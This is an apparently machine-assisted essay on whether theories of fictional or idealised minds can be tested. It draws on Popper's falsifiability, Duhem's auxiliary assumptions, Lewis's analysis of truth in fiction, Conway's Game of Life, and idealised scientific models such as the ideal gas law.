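# Can theories about fictional or idealised minds be tested by observation?

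## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Theories about minds often describe minds that nobody could meet. Economists reason about a shopper whose preferences never conflict, philosophers about a thinker who never makes a mistake in logic, and computer scientists about "agents" in general, whether or not anyone has built one. Literary critics argue over the motives of people in novels. A common complaint is that no observation could count against such theories, because there is no real mind that they could describe incorrectly. They would then be in the same position as theories about a fictional universe. The question belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that deals with what people can know and how they can know it. Most of the difficulty is in working out what such theories describe and what it takes to test any theory.

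Sherlock Holmes is a *fictional mind*. He exists only in Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, and his features depend on the text and on what readers may infer from it. For example, he plays the violin because Doyle wrote that he does.

A perfect calculator of probabilities is an example of an *idealised mind*. Given any evidence and any hypothesis, it instantly returns exactly the probability that the evidence warrants, without errors or memory limits. Nobody believes such a mind exists. Theorists deliberately make these false assumptions because a reasoner that never tires or forgets is easier to analyse, much as physicists leave friction out of a first calculation to simplify it.

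A *generic mind* is any system, real or merely possible, that satisfies a stated definition of a mind or agent, such as "any agent that pursues goals". Depending on the definition, generic minds may include people, dogs, chess programs and an endless range of things that have never existed. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) equates minds with software and sets out to prove facts about all of them, such as that there are infinitely many, without needing to inspect any. Some claims about generic minds are much broader than others, and Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* treats a claim about all possible AIs as much more dubious than a claim about at least one.

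The categories can overlap. Doyle wrote Holmes as something close to an ideal reasoner, and a perfect calculator of probabilities would count as an agent on many definitions. The categories differ in whether the mind's features come from a text, a deliberate simplification or a definition.

### The argument

In numbered premises, the complaint runs as follows.

1. The only way to test a theory is to observe its subject.
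2. The subject of this theory is no real mind.
3. So a mismatch between the theory and real minds does not count against the theory.

Conclusion: the theory is as unfalsifiable as a theory about a fictional universe.

Critics use this argument to dismiss a theory of ideal reasoning as make-believe. Defenders of the theory may use most of the same argument to dismiss experiments in which people reason badly, by saying that the theory was never about those people.

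Each step has some support. We check a theory of tides by looking at the sea, and a biologist who had studied only cats would have no grounds for saying that a theory of octopuses had failed. If a theory could be tested without observing its subject, it is hard to see what would stop any fact from counting for or against it.

Holmes plainly has no real mind to observe. Neither does the perfect calculator, because the theorist defines it as having abilities that no creature has. The generic agent is a less clear case, because real people do seem to be agents that pursue goals. But the theorist reasons from the definition, and almost everything that meets it is merely possible. For example, Yampolskiy's argument that there are infinitely many minds doesn't depend on any animals existing.

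It then seems to follow that how real minds behave cannot count against the theory. If a police detective looks at a stranger's hands and fails to guess his trade, we learn nothing about Holmes. Nor does a student's mistake on a probability problem show what a perfect calculator would have answered; instead, the teacher uses the perfect answer to mark the student wrong.

The comparison with fictional universes also has some force. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, imagines an English professor who teaches that Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional author", as one can tell from the "alienated resublimation" in his books. The professor's only explanation of alienated resublimation is that retropositional authors have it. A student could repeat both claims in an exam and still have no idea what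 to expect from the books. Yudkowsky calls beliefs that connect only to each other "floating". The suspicion behind the numbered argument is that a theory of ideal minds is an elaborate case of this, with theorems that rest on definitions and no connection to anything observable.

### Falsifiability

A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper gives two examples in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. A dry day would contradict "It will rain here tomorrow", but no weather could contradict "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow". Popper proposed falsifiability as the criterion that separates empirical science from everything else. He also argued that the more possible observations a claim rules out, the more information it carries. The second claim about rain rules out none, so it carries no information about the weather.

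Observation can refute a universal law but cannot prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Popper's example of the law of conservation of energy, which amounts to the claim that there is no perpetual motion machine. One working machine would refute the law, however many earlier machines had failed.

Popper's view of theoretical systems also bears on fictional universes. There are presumably infinitely many consistent systems that someone could write down, each describing a logically possible world, and empirical science aims to represent just one of those worlds. A system therefore needs to do more than be consistent and describe things a person could in principle experience. Popper singles out the system that represents our world by the fact that people have tested it and it has stood up to the tests. A novel can be consistent and full of things to see and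 touch, but nobody puts it forward for testing as an account of the actual London.

Popper's favourite contrast came from Vienna in 1919. As he tells it in *Science* (1957), Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly shifted away from it. Arthur Eddington's expedition photographed such stars during an eclipse, when the sun's glare does not hide them. Astronomers could then compare distances on those photographs with distances on photographs of the same stars at night. If there had been no shift, the theory would have failed.

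Popper found no such risk in the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler. He considered one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian explains the first by repression and the second by sublimation. An Adlerian explains both by feelings of inferiority, since each man needed to prove to himself that he dared to act. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that either theory could not explain. Later in the lecture, which also circulates as *Science as Falsification* (2024), he says Freud's story of the ego, the super-ego and the id has no stronger claim to scientific status than Homer's stories from Olympus.

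So the comparison between a theory of mind and a body of fiction has a precedent. But Popper's charge differs from the numbered argument. Freud had real patients, and Popper objected, fairly or not, that the theory fitted whatever they did. An *empty theory* is one that is compatible with every possible observation of the kind it is about. The theory of the perfect calculator does not look empty. For a given body of evidence it picks out one number and excludes all the others, and if such a calculator existed, any error it made would be easy to detect. The objection in the numbered argument is that no such calculator exists. A theory might escape refutation in either way, and answering one charge does not answer the other.

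### Auxiliary assumptions

If a hypothesis implies an observation that turns out to be false, the hypothesis is also false, since a true statement cannot imply a false one. The encyclopedia article *Falsifiability* gives the example of Newton's theory of gravitation, which predicts the wrong rate of rotation for Mercury's orbit. However, a hypothesis hardly ever implies an observation by itself.

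The French physicist Pierre Duhem illustrates this with the theory of light in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton and his followers took light to consist of tiny, very fast projectiles. Together with assumptions about how transparent matter attracts and repels the projectiles, this implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that this result showed the system as a whole was false, but not where the error lay. The mistake might have been in the assumptions about attraction and repulsion, and he thought physicists would have found a projectile theory that fit Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try.

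Such further claims are *auxiliary assumptions*, assumptions that someone needs to derive a prediction from a theory and can blame if the prediction fails. Physicists sometimes shift the blame this way. Otto Wiener set out to refute F. E. Neumann's claim about the direction in which polarised light vibrates. From that claim he derived a pattern of light and dark bands in his apparatus, but no bands appeared. His derivation also assumed, among other things, that the intensity of light depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's claim by tying intensity to potential energy instead.

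Predictions about minds depend at least as heavily on assumptions outside the theory. Suppose a theory predicts that a rational chooser will take the larger of two cash prizes, but a volunteer takes the smaller. The theory may be wrong about her, or she may have misread the card, doubted that the experimenter would pay, or thought it greedy to take more.

Popper conceded that a determined defender can always save a theory from refutation by adding an assumption or changing a definition. He answered that scientists should refuse to do this, and said in the lecture that they should agree before a test which observations would refute the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also allowed that a single conflicting observation is never enough in practice, because instruments and observers can be wrong. Whether a theory is open to refutation therefore depends partly on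 the auxiliary assumptions people attach to it and partly on how they respond when a prediction fails.

### Likelihood ratios

Most evidence counts for or against a theory by degree, without contradicting it outright. A standard measure of the strength of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on another. For example, suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. Theory T gives one of them a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. Theory U gives every outcome a probability of 0.1. A third theory, H, gives the highest probability to the same outcome as T, but that probability is lower than 0.9.

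| Theory | Probability of the favoured outcome | Probability of each other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0.9 | about 0.011 |
| U | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| H | 0.19 | 0.09 |

If the favoured outcome occurs, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, which supports T over U by 9 to 1. If any other outcome occurs, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.011, which supports U over T by 9 to 1. Someone who initially thought T and U equally probable, and ruled out all others, should now give the supported theory a probability of 0.9.

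H gains much less support when its prediction succeeds. The favoured outcome supports H over U by only 1.9 to 1, and any other outcome supports U over H by only about 1.1 to 1. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a theory that spreads them thinly risks little and can gain little. The evidence can still favour U by 9 to 1, but only when a bolder rival has assigned nearly all its probability to one outcome and a different one occurs.

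T gives each of the ten outcomes some probability, so no result of this experiment could strictly falsify it, but nine of the ten would count heavily against it. The numbered argument therefore has to show that every observation of real minds is exactly as probable whether a theory of ideal minds is true or false, so that the ratio is always 1. It is not enough to show that no observation strictly contradicts the theory.

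Ratios also explain why a good fit may persuade nobody. In *Must a theory be falsifiable to contribute to good science?*, a discussion among four researchers in The Transmitter, Stephanie Palmer recalls asking whether cells in the retina carry as much information about what comes next as is mathematically possible. The cells came very close to the limit and her team declared success, but the reviewers were hostile. Her first result supplied the numerator of the ratio, how well the theory fit the data, but not the denominator, how well a rival fit the same data. Palmer concluded that she needed to know whether the textbook model of those cells would also come close to the limit. When she ran it, it fell short, and after that she had a much easier time publishing.

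### Unfalsifiable, untested, false, useless

Critics often treat these four words as interchangeable, though none of them implies another. The numbered argument, if it succeeds, shows that a theory of ideal minds is unfalsifiable, but calling the theory false or useless would require a separate argument.

An unfalsifiable claim can be true or false. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is unfalsifiable and true. "Somewhere there is a perpetual motion machine" is unfalsifiable because no finite search could rule one out, but it is false if energy is conserved. As Popper pointed out, the negation of a testable statement need not be testable. A claim can also fit every observation and still have content. *Confirmable and influential Metaphysics* (Banno, 2020) quotes the philosopher John Watkins, who held that doctrines such as determinism are compatible with any finite set of observations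 but still factual, because some empirical theories are incompatible with them.

A claim is *not yet tested* when a test exists but nobody has run it. Einstein's prediction about starlight was untested until 1919, when it passed. The practical obstacles to running a test may be very large. Grace Lindsay, who moderated the discussion in The Transmitter, gives the example of a theory that could be checked only by knowing the strength of every connection between neurons in a human brain. She distinguishes this from a theory about an undetectable entity, which no amount of data could test.

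False theories can be useful. For example, engineers still rely on Newton's theory of gravitation, although it doesn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. A claim can also be falsifiable, untested and quite possibly true, yet useless, such as the claim that a particular sugar bowl holds an even number of grains.

Unfalsifiable ideas can also be useful. Popper himself credited speculative atomism with helping science advance before anyone could test it. The neuroscientist Cian O'Donnell doubts that theories built on abstractions such as attention are falsifiable, but values them for the experiments they prompt, so long as nobody takes them too seriously. David Barack does not object to an untestable theory if it is joined to a part that makes testable predictions.

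## How claims about a fictional world are checked

The numbered argument concludes that theories of ideal minds are in the same position as a theory about a fictional universe. That is a criticism only if claims about a fictional universe can't be wrong, but readers treat some of them as wrong. A quiz contestant gets the point for answering that Holmes lives in Baker Street, but not for answering Berlin. Each answer is short for "In the Holmes stories, he lives in ...", which can be true or false even though Holmes never existed.

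It is harder to say what makes the longer sentence true. Badura (2016), in *Truth in Fiction via Non-Standard Belief Revision*, uses examples to argue that neither the text nor the author's intentions always settle it. As far as Badura knows, Doyle never wrote that Holmes is human, but in the stories he is. The narrator of Vladimir Nabokov's *The Eye* reports that he is dead, but turns out to be alive. An author may intend a hero to be charming but write a self-centred boor. And J. R. R. Tolkien presumably never considered whether the hobbit Frodo has an odd or an even number of hairs on his feet, yet in *The Lord of the Rings* the number must be one or the other.

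### Lewis's analysis

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Truth in fiction* (1978), gave the answer that later writers usually start from. His answer relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways everything could have been.

In some possible worlds, someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact. Doyle made the stories up in our world, but in each of those worlds a doctor called Watson shared rooms with a detective and wrote down what he knew. A world does not belong to this group just because its events match the stories. Saul Kripke had objected that a real man might by coincidence have done everything Holmes does, and Doyle's stories would still be fiction. Lewis (1983) replies in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* that the coincidence would not make the storyteller someone who knew the facts and passed them on.

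In some of these worlds Holmes has a third nostril, since nothing Doyle wrote rules it out, and in others he visits the moons of Saturn between cases. Lewis therefore keeps only the worlds that depart from a chosen background no more than the stories require. Roughly, a claim is true in the fiction if it holds in all the worlds he keeps, so Holmes has no third nostril and never visits Saturn's moons. More exactly, "In the fiction, A" is true when, among the worlds where the fiction is known fact, some world where A holds differs less from the background than any world where A fails.

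Lewis says the background can be either the actual world, including facts that neither the author nor the readers knew, or the world as the community in which the fiction originated generally believed it to be. The two usually give the same answer. Baker Street is closer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo, and Doyle's first readers would have agreed, so Holmes lives closer to Paddington on either choice. The answers differ where the original audience was mistaken. Suppose people who thought the earth was flat told a story about a shepherd and never mentioned the earth's shape. The shepherd lives on a round earth if the background is the actual world, and on a flat one if it is the world as the tellers believed it to be.

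### The snake in "The Speckled Band"

Lewis discusses a case in which the choice of background determines whether Holmes solved a murder. In Tearle's (2017) summary of "The Speckled Band", Holmes inspects the bedroom where a young woman died and notices a dummy bell-rope. He concludes that a venomous snake entered the room and climbed down the rope onto the bed. The murderer, her stepfather, later dies of the snake's bite.

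Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) reprints a 1970 passage in which the zoologist Carl Gans argued that the snake could not have climbed the rope. He took it to be a Russell's viper. That species is not a constrictor, so according to Gans it cannot use concertina movement, in which a snake grips with one bunched part of its body while it stretches out or draws up the rest. Gans concluded that either the snake reached its victim some other way or the case remains open.

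If the background is the actual world, we can use facts about real vipers to judge Holmes's conclusion that the snake climbed the rope. Lewis noticed that Doyle never quite confirms this conclusion. Holmes is therefore mistaken in some worlds where the story is known fact, and these worlds are closer to ours than worlds where vipers can do what real vipers cannot. If the background is the beliefs of Doyle's public, Holmes is right, because hardly any of those readers can have had views on concertina movement, which a snake would need to climb the rope.

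Gans also needed an auxiliary assumption about the snake's species. Holmes calls it a swamp adder, the deadliest snake in India. Klauber (1948), in *The Truth About the Speckled Band*, thought it obvious that no adder could have caused the deaths, but he found the bulky, lethargic Russell's viper just as incredible a suggestion. If no real snake fits, every world in which the story is known fact contains a species that ours lacks, and the anatomy of Russell's viper has no clear bearing on what that species can climb. A reader can therefore defend Holmes's account by denying that the snake is a Russell's viper, much as Poincaré defended Neumann's claim about polarised light.

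The choice between actual facts and period beliefs as background also affects claims about fictional minds. A critic who diagnoses Hamlet using clinical research relies on actual facts, so a new discovery in psychiatry could change what that critic should say about him. A critic who relies on Elizabethan beliefs about melancholy has to consult historical documents instead. Both use real evidence to support a claim about a fictional mind, but neither could cite Hamlet's behaviour as evidence about real patients.

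Neither background covers everything that readers take for granted. Lewis imagines a tale about a dragon called Scrulch, who breathes fire even if the tale contains very little about it, because dragons in other tales do. His 1983 postscripts explain this by treating storytelling as a shared game of make-believe, in which the audience combines information from several storytellers as a historian combines sources. García-Carpintero, in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, argues that Lewis's account survives the standard objections if it is developed in this direction. *Fictional truth* defends the simpler rule that actual facts fill in the background, though it quotes Stacie Friend's verdict that the rule is widely thought not to hold universally. These accounts disagree about which evidence settles a claim about a story, but they all assume that some such claims are wrong.

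### Gaps and contradictions

Some questions about a story have no answer. The philosopher Terence Parsons asked whether Holmes has a mole on his back. Doyle never mentions one, and many real men have one while many don't, so Holmes has a mole there in some of the closest worlds and lacks one in others. On Lewis's analysis, it is neither true in the stories that Holmes has a mole nor true that he lacks one. If Holmes were real, a doctor could settle the question by examining him.

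The stories can also narrow a question down without settling it. Futility Closet's *A Glass Darkly* (2020) describes a scene in which a bookseller offers Watson three titles and says that the five volumes would fill a gap on his shelf. The magistrate S. Tupper Bigelow pointed out that either two of the titles must have two volumes each or one must have three. The scene does not show which of these is right. Badura makes the corresponding point about logic. In *The Lord of the Rings*, it is true that Frodo either is or is not left-handed, although neither alternative is true there on its own.

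William D'Alessandro, in *Explicitism about Truth in Fiction*, thinks fictions leave far more unsettled than Lewis allows. Doyle could have written another story in which Holmes reveals a third nostril. Readers would have found it silly but not contradictory. If it had already been true in the stories that Holmes has no third nostril, the new story would have contradicted them, so it was not already true. The same argument applies to any other unstated detail, and D'Alessandro concludes that nothing is true in a fiction beyond what its text states or implies.

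A defender of Lewis can answer that a new story changes which worlds are relevant. If we count only the stories Doyle published, Holmes has an ordinary nose in the closest worlds, but adding the extra story changes that. What is true in the stories would then depend on which stories exist, just as the answer to "Which is the longest?" does, and a reader who had assumed an ordinary nose would have been right about the stories so far. This seems closer to how people read, though it makes many truths about fiction provisional.

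Lewis's analysis needs an extra step when a fiction contradicts itself. Doyle put Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another, but Watson has only one wound. No possible world contains a single wound like that, so nobody in any world tells all the stories as known fact. Without the extra step, the analysis would make every claim true in the stories. Lewis avoids this by dividing an inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments and asking what is true in each.

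Lewis at first suggested counting a claim as true if it holds in every consistent fragment of the stories. Watson then has a wound, but neither of the locations Doyle gave for it counts as true. By 1983 Lewis preferred to count a claim as true if it holds in at least one fragment. It is then true that the wound is in the shoulder and true that it is in the leg, but not true that it is in both. As a result, readers can no longer safely combine two truths about a story to infer a third. Badura argues that the method also fails when a contradiction is essential to the plot, as it is in Graham Priest's *Sylvan's Box*. If the two reports were about a real veteran, at least one would be mistaken, and an examination would show which.

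### The thermometer and the next volume

Nobody can use a thermometer to check the temperature in Harry Potter's cupboard under the stairs, johnswentworth (2025) points out in *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking*, a post on the forum LessWrong. At best, he writes, he could make up a reading and convince the books' author to declare it part of the story. The reading could be wrong only if it contradicted what the author had already stated. Physical reality, by contrast, can "push back against us", and it affects people even where they have no words or symbols for it.

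On Lewis's analysis, a made-up temperature reading for Harry's cupboard can be false even though the books never mention the temperature. Harry sleeps there and comes out unharmed, and people like him could not survive 90 degrees Celsius, so a reading of 90 would be false in the story. But there is probably no fact about whether the cupboard is at 15 or 16 degrees, whereas a real cupboard has a temperature even when nobody has measured it.

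In a reply to the post, Dagon preferred the word "scenario" to "world", because a world ought to be consistent on a large scale and many fictions are not. This fits the cases of the mole and the wound. Another reader, Aprillion, objected that no thermometer can measure the temperature of the plasma in certain solar flares either, and that physicists may disagree about what "thermal" means there even if they agree about every particle. So the lack of a usable instrument does not show that something is fictional. But a flare contains particles that move the same way whatever physicists call it, and Harry's cupboard contains none.

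A theory about a story can face a serious test if the story is unfinished. In the sixth Harry Potter novel, published in 2005, the teacher Severus Snape kills the headmaster, and readers argued for two years about whether he had really changed sides. The theory that he was still loyal was falsifiable, since the seventh novel could have contradicted it. That novel showed that Snape had been loyal all along, which refuted the theory that he had changed sides.

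Those readers were observing a text, and their theories were in effect predictions about what J. K. Rowling would publish. They might have learned something from the result about how she plots, but not about how real double agents behave. If Snape had turned out to be a traitor, that would not have been evidence that real informants are less trustworthy.

The author's choice also made the answer true. D'Alessandro observes that once Tolkien had written *The Lord of the Rings*, it became true in *The Hobbit*, an earlier book, that the ring Bilbo finds is the One Ring, an ancient artefact made by a powerful being. An archive that exposes a real spy, by contrast, only reveals loyalties the spy already had.

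### The Game of Life

An author can fill a gap in a story however she likes, but in some invented worlds the rules determine what happens. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, for example, takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. The starting pattern and these rules together fix the state of every cell at every later step.

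Conway conjectured that no finite pattern in the Game of Life could grow for ever, and in 1970 he offered a prize of 50 dollars for a proof or a disproof. Later that year, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led by Bill Gosper built a counterexample, a "gun" that releases gliders. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears after four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. The gun returns to its starting arrangement every 30 steps and releases one new glider each time. The gliders travel away without hitting anything, so there are a hundred of them after 3,000 steps, and their number grows without limit.

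This was a discovery in a way that no revelation about Holmes could be. Conway had invented the rules and was still wrong about what they implied. Doyle could have given Holmes a third nostril just by writing that he had one, but Conway could not have made his conjecture true by decree, because changing the rules would only have produced a different game. The game also has no gaps of the kind the stories leave about whether Holmes has a mole on his back. Every pattern either eventually dies out or does not, even though no general method can decide which for every pattern.

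Mateusz Bagiński made a related point in reply to johnswentworth, using the monster group, an enormous structure in abstract algebra. It probably has no instance outside the minds and computers that study it, so it is fictional by the post's standard. But Bagiński thinks that work on it can be just as real as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which concerns counting numbers. If claims could be checked only against physical reality, it would be hard to explain what happened to Conway's conjecture.

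The gun still provides no evidence about nature. Gosper's group did observe it on the screen of a physical computer, but if a cell had come to life with only two live neighbours, they would have looked for a fault in the machine or the program, not changed the rules. The gun also follows from the rules whatever the universe is like. The probability that the rules of Life permit a gun is therefore 1 on any two rival hypotheses about, for example, how colonies of bacteria spread, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gun favours neither hypothesis. To test whether a colony follows Conway's rules, a biologist would have to observe the colony.

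### From a stipulation to the real world

These cases show the difference between two activities that the comparison with fiction conflates. One is finding out what follows from a stipulation made in a story, a set of rules or a definition. The other is finding out whether anything real satisfies the stipulation, or comes close. People can make mistakes in either, but correct them differently. Gans could criticise Holmes's solution, and Gosper could refute Conway's conjecture, without finding a real Holmes or a real colony of cells.

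The perfect calculator of probabilities from the numbered argument raises both kinds of question. A theorist can make a mistake in working out what it would conclude from a given body of evidence, and a colleague can find the mistake with pencil and paper. How closely any human being resembles the calculator depends on facts about human beings, which calculation alone cannot establish. Philosophers who compare scientific models with fictions face the same two kinds of question.

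Lewis allows that a story can also contribute to the second activity. A convincing story about a dignified beggar could show that such a person is possible. A story may also put into words something its readers had not noticed, despite having plenty of evidence for it, although Lewis adds that the story cannot replace that evidence. People sometimes need a fiction to state a fact. For example, he suggests that a schlemiel is someone who strikingly resembles a certain fictional character called Schlemiel. Calling a neighbour a schlemiel therefore makes a claim about a real man, and observing how he handles everyday tasks for a few weeks could show that the claim is false.

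## How science tests idealised models against real things

Calling a neighbour a schlemiel compares a real man with a character nobody could meet. Physicists routinely make the same kind of comparison. Introductory textbooks are full of frictionless planes and ideal gases, but every real surface has some friction, and the molecules of real gases take up room and attract one another. The numbered argument depends on the assumption that a theory can be tested only by observing its subject. If that were right, nobody could have tested the theory of ideal gases, because there are no ideal gases to observe.

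### Models and theoretical hypotheses

In *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, the philosopher Ronald Giere distinguishes a model from the claims people make with it. On his account, a scientist creates a model by defining a type of system. An ideal gas, for example, is anything whose pressure P, volume V and temperature T satisfy the equation PV = kT, where k is a constant. No measurement could refute this definition, since a gas that doesn't satisfy the equation isn't an ideal gas. To make a claim about the world with the model, a scientist has to pick out a real system, match its features to those of the model and claim that it behaves in the same way. Giere calls such a claim a *theoretical hypothesis*, and it is true or false.

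Giere later described a theoretical hypothesis as only the claim that an identifiable real system is similar to a model "in indicated respects and degrees" (quoted in Toon 2012, *Similarity and Scientific Representation*). His example is that the positions and velocities of the earth and moon are very close to those of two particles that obey Newton's laws.

*How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere, 2004) shows that a model can be tested only once someone uses it to represent a particular real thing. Suppose a physicist writes down an equation for an object pulled back towards its resting position by a force proportional to its displacement. The equation could describe a pendulum with a small swing, the end of a bending beam or a molecule of two atoms. If she adds that it concerns a mass on a spring, the mass and spring are still imaginary. She can test the model once she applies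 it to a real one-kilogram mass in her laboratory, on a spring that pulls back with 40 newtons for every metre of stretch. The mass in the model takes about 0.99 seconds to bob up and down once, and she can time the real one with a stopwatch to see how closely it matches.

The statement "In the model, each cycle takes 0.99 seconds" is like "In the Holmes stories, he lives in Baker Street", and a colleague can check it by calculation. "This mass takes within one per cent of 0.99 seconds" is a theoretical hypothesis, which we can settle only by timing the mass with a stopwatch.

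Anything resembles anything else in some way, so a claim that a model is similar to its target is empty until someone specifies in what respects and to what degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* points out. James Watson built a model of DNA from tin and cardboard, and claimed that it resembled DNA in physical structure, not in material. The angles in his model didn't exactly match the bonding angles that chemists later measured, but they were close enough to support the conclusion that DNA is a double helix.

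Toon objects that Giere's account counts too many things as models. Suppose a customer has inspected one car, and a salesperson tells her that a second car from the same production line has the same engine size and top speed. She now has a hypothesis that the two cars are similar, but neither car represents the other. Toon seems right about this, which is a problem for a theory of representation but not for an account of testing. The customer could still find that the hypothesis is false by opening the second car's bonnet and seeing a smaller engine.

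### Einstein on geometry

Geometry raised the same puzzle long before anyone had a theory of gases, since a geometer's line has no width and nobody has ever seen one. In *Geometry and Experience*, a lecture to the Prussian Academy of Sciences, Einstein (1921) considered the axiom that exactly one straight line passes through any two points. He preferred to treat the axioms as definitions of "point" and "straight line", which have no other meaning in geometry, rather than follow an older view that everybody knows what a straight line is and the axiom states an obvious truth about it. On Einstein's view, the theorems follow with certainty but carry no information about real objects.

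Einstein turned Euclid's geometry into a claim about the world by adding the proposition that solid bodies fit together as Euclid's bodies do. He called the result "practical geometry" and regarded it as a natural science. Surveyors and astronomers often add the rule that light travels in straight lines. Suppose observers on three mountain tops measure the angles between their lines of sight, and the total differs from 180 degrees by more than instrument error could explain. Euclid's theorem about triangles would still follow from his axioms, but the observers would have refuted the combination of his geometry and the claim that their lines of sight are straight in his sense.

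When a prediction fails, scientists still have to decide which of the assumptions behind it to give up. Henri Poincaré argued that physicists could always keep Euclidean geometry. Real bodies expand with heat and bend under force, so geometry yields predictions only in combination with physical laws, and someone who wants to keep the geometry can change the laws instead.

Einstein conceded that Poincaré was right in the long run but refused to follow his advice. On a rotating disc, a measuring rod laid along the rim contracts in its direction of motion, while a rod laid from the centre to the rim does not. More rods therefore fit around the rim than Euclid's geometry allows for a circle of that width. Einstein concluded that rods on the disc do not obey Euclid's rules. He said he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without this step, which a physicist who had already decided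 to keep Euclid's geometry whatever happened would have had no reason to take.

He also answered the complaint that perfectly rigid rods do not exist. A physicist can determine the state of a real rod accurately enough to use it in place of a rigid one. For example, a steel rod one metre long grows by about a hundredth of a millimetre when it warms by one degree Celsius. If she knows its temperature to within a degree, the error from thermal expansion is at most about a hundredth of a millimetre, which is small enough for most purposes.

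### One mole of carbon dioxide

The ideal gas law predicts the pressure in any flask of gas. For one mole, a chemist's standard amount, the constant k is about 0.0821 if we measure pressure in atmospheres, volume in litres and temperature in kelvins. In a one-litre flask at 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, the pressure should therefore be 0.0821 × 300, or about 24.6 atmospheres.

There are two obvious reasons to distrust this figure. Real molecules take up room, so they have less space to move in than the flask's full volume, and this raises the pressure. They also attract one another, which lowers it. The Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals put both effects back into the equation. For one mole, his version is

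P = kT / (V − b) − a / V²

where b allows for the size of the molecules and a for their attraction. Purdue University's *Deviations from the Ideal Gas Law* gives a = 3.592 and b = 0.04267 for carbon dioxide, in units that match those above. In the one-litre flask, the size of the molecules adds about 1.1 atmospheres and their attraction removes about 3.6, which leaves 22.1.

| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Difference, as a share of the ideal figure |
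|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 24.6 atm | 22.1 atm | 10% |
| 5 litres | 4.92 atm | 4.82 atm | 2% |
| 25 litres | 0.985 atm | 0.981 atm | 0.4% |

The gap shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the volume, because molecules that are far apart hardly affect one another. A chemist who can tolerate an error of one per cent can therefore calculate in advance that the ideal law is accurate enough for carbon dioxide at this temperature if each mole has a little over ten litres.

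The direction of the error is also predictable, and it can differ between gases. Helium atoms attract one another very weakly, so their size matters more than their attraction. For helium in the one-litre flask, the ideal law again gives 24.6 atmospheres, but van der Waals's equation gives 25.2. The ideal figure should therefore be too high for carbon dioxide and too low for helium. If gauges showed the opposite, the explanation of the error would be wrong, and the fact that ideal gases do not exist would not rescue it.

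The figures of 22.1 and 25.2 are calculated from a second model, so only a gauge reading can show whether they are more accurate than 24.6. According to Purdue University, van der Waals's equation fits the behaviour of real gases much better than the ideal gas law does, but it is less general because a and b differ from gas to gas.

Chemists can calculate a and b without using the pressure in the one-litre flask. As Tel Aviv University's *Van der Waals equation* explains, both numbers can be worked out from the gas's critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the difference between liquid and gas disappears. For carbon dioxide, this is 304.1 K and about 73 atmospheres. Once the critical point has been measured, a and b are fixed, so a good match with the pressure in the flask can't be explained by someone having adjusted two numbers to fit it.

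### Fresnel's bright spot

Giere draws the same lesson from an episode in optics. Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of diffraction, the way light spreads at the edges of objects, for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. Most of the judges believed that light consists of particles. Fresnel's calculations agreed with the known patterns for straight edges and narrow slits, but the judges were apparently not satisfied.

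Giere thinks the members were right to hold out. Fresnel had refused to consider any model that gave the wrong pattern for a straight edge, so any model he put forward was almost certain to fit that pattern, even if it was wrong about diffraction in general.

Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the commissioners, then worked out that on Fresnel's theory the shadow of a disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Nobody involved had seen such a spot, and Poisson seems to have expected none. François Arago did the experiment, the spot appeared, and the commission gave Fresnel the prize.

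For Giere, a good test has a low probability α of rejecting a true hypothesis and a low probability β of accepting a false one. He doesn't think hypotheses should have probabilities, but low values of α and β also produce a large likelihood ratio. If both are 0.05, a successful prediction favours the hypothesis by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. For the straight edge, β was close to 1, so the successful prediction was almost no evidence for the hypothesis. Similarly, a theory of idealised minds gains little support from fitting known behaviour if its author adjusted it until it fit.

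Fresnel's success also shows that a claim of approximate truth can fail. His first model used waves that vibrate along the direction of travel, although light waves vibrate across it. The two kinds of wave give similar results for diffraction, but polarisation requires vibration across the direction of travel. The first model was therefore not even approximately true as a theory of polarisation, and calling it an idealisation would not have changed that.

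Jones, who discusses how evidence bears on general relativity and particle physics, points out that scientists treat some highly idealised hypotheses as having a limited domain rather than as refuted. This is reasonable for the ideal gas law, because van der Waals's equation shows where the domain ends before anyone takes a measurement. If scientists could find a theory's limits only by waiting for it to fail and excluding each failure, the theory would amount to the empty claim that it holds wherever it holds.

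### Models as fictions

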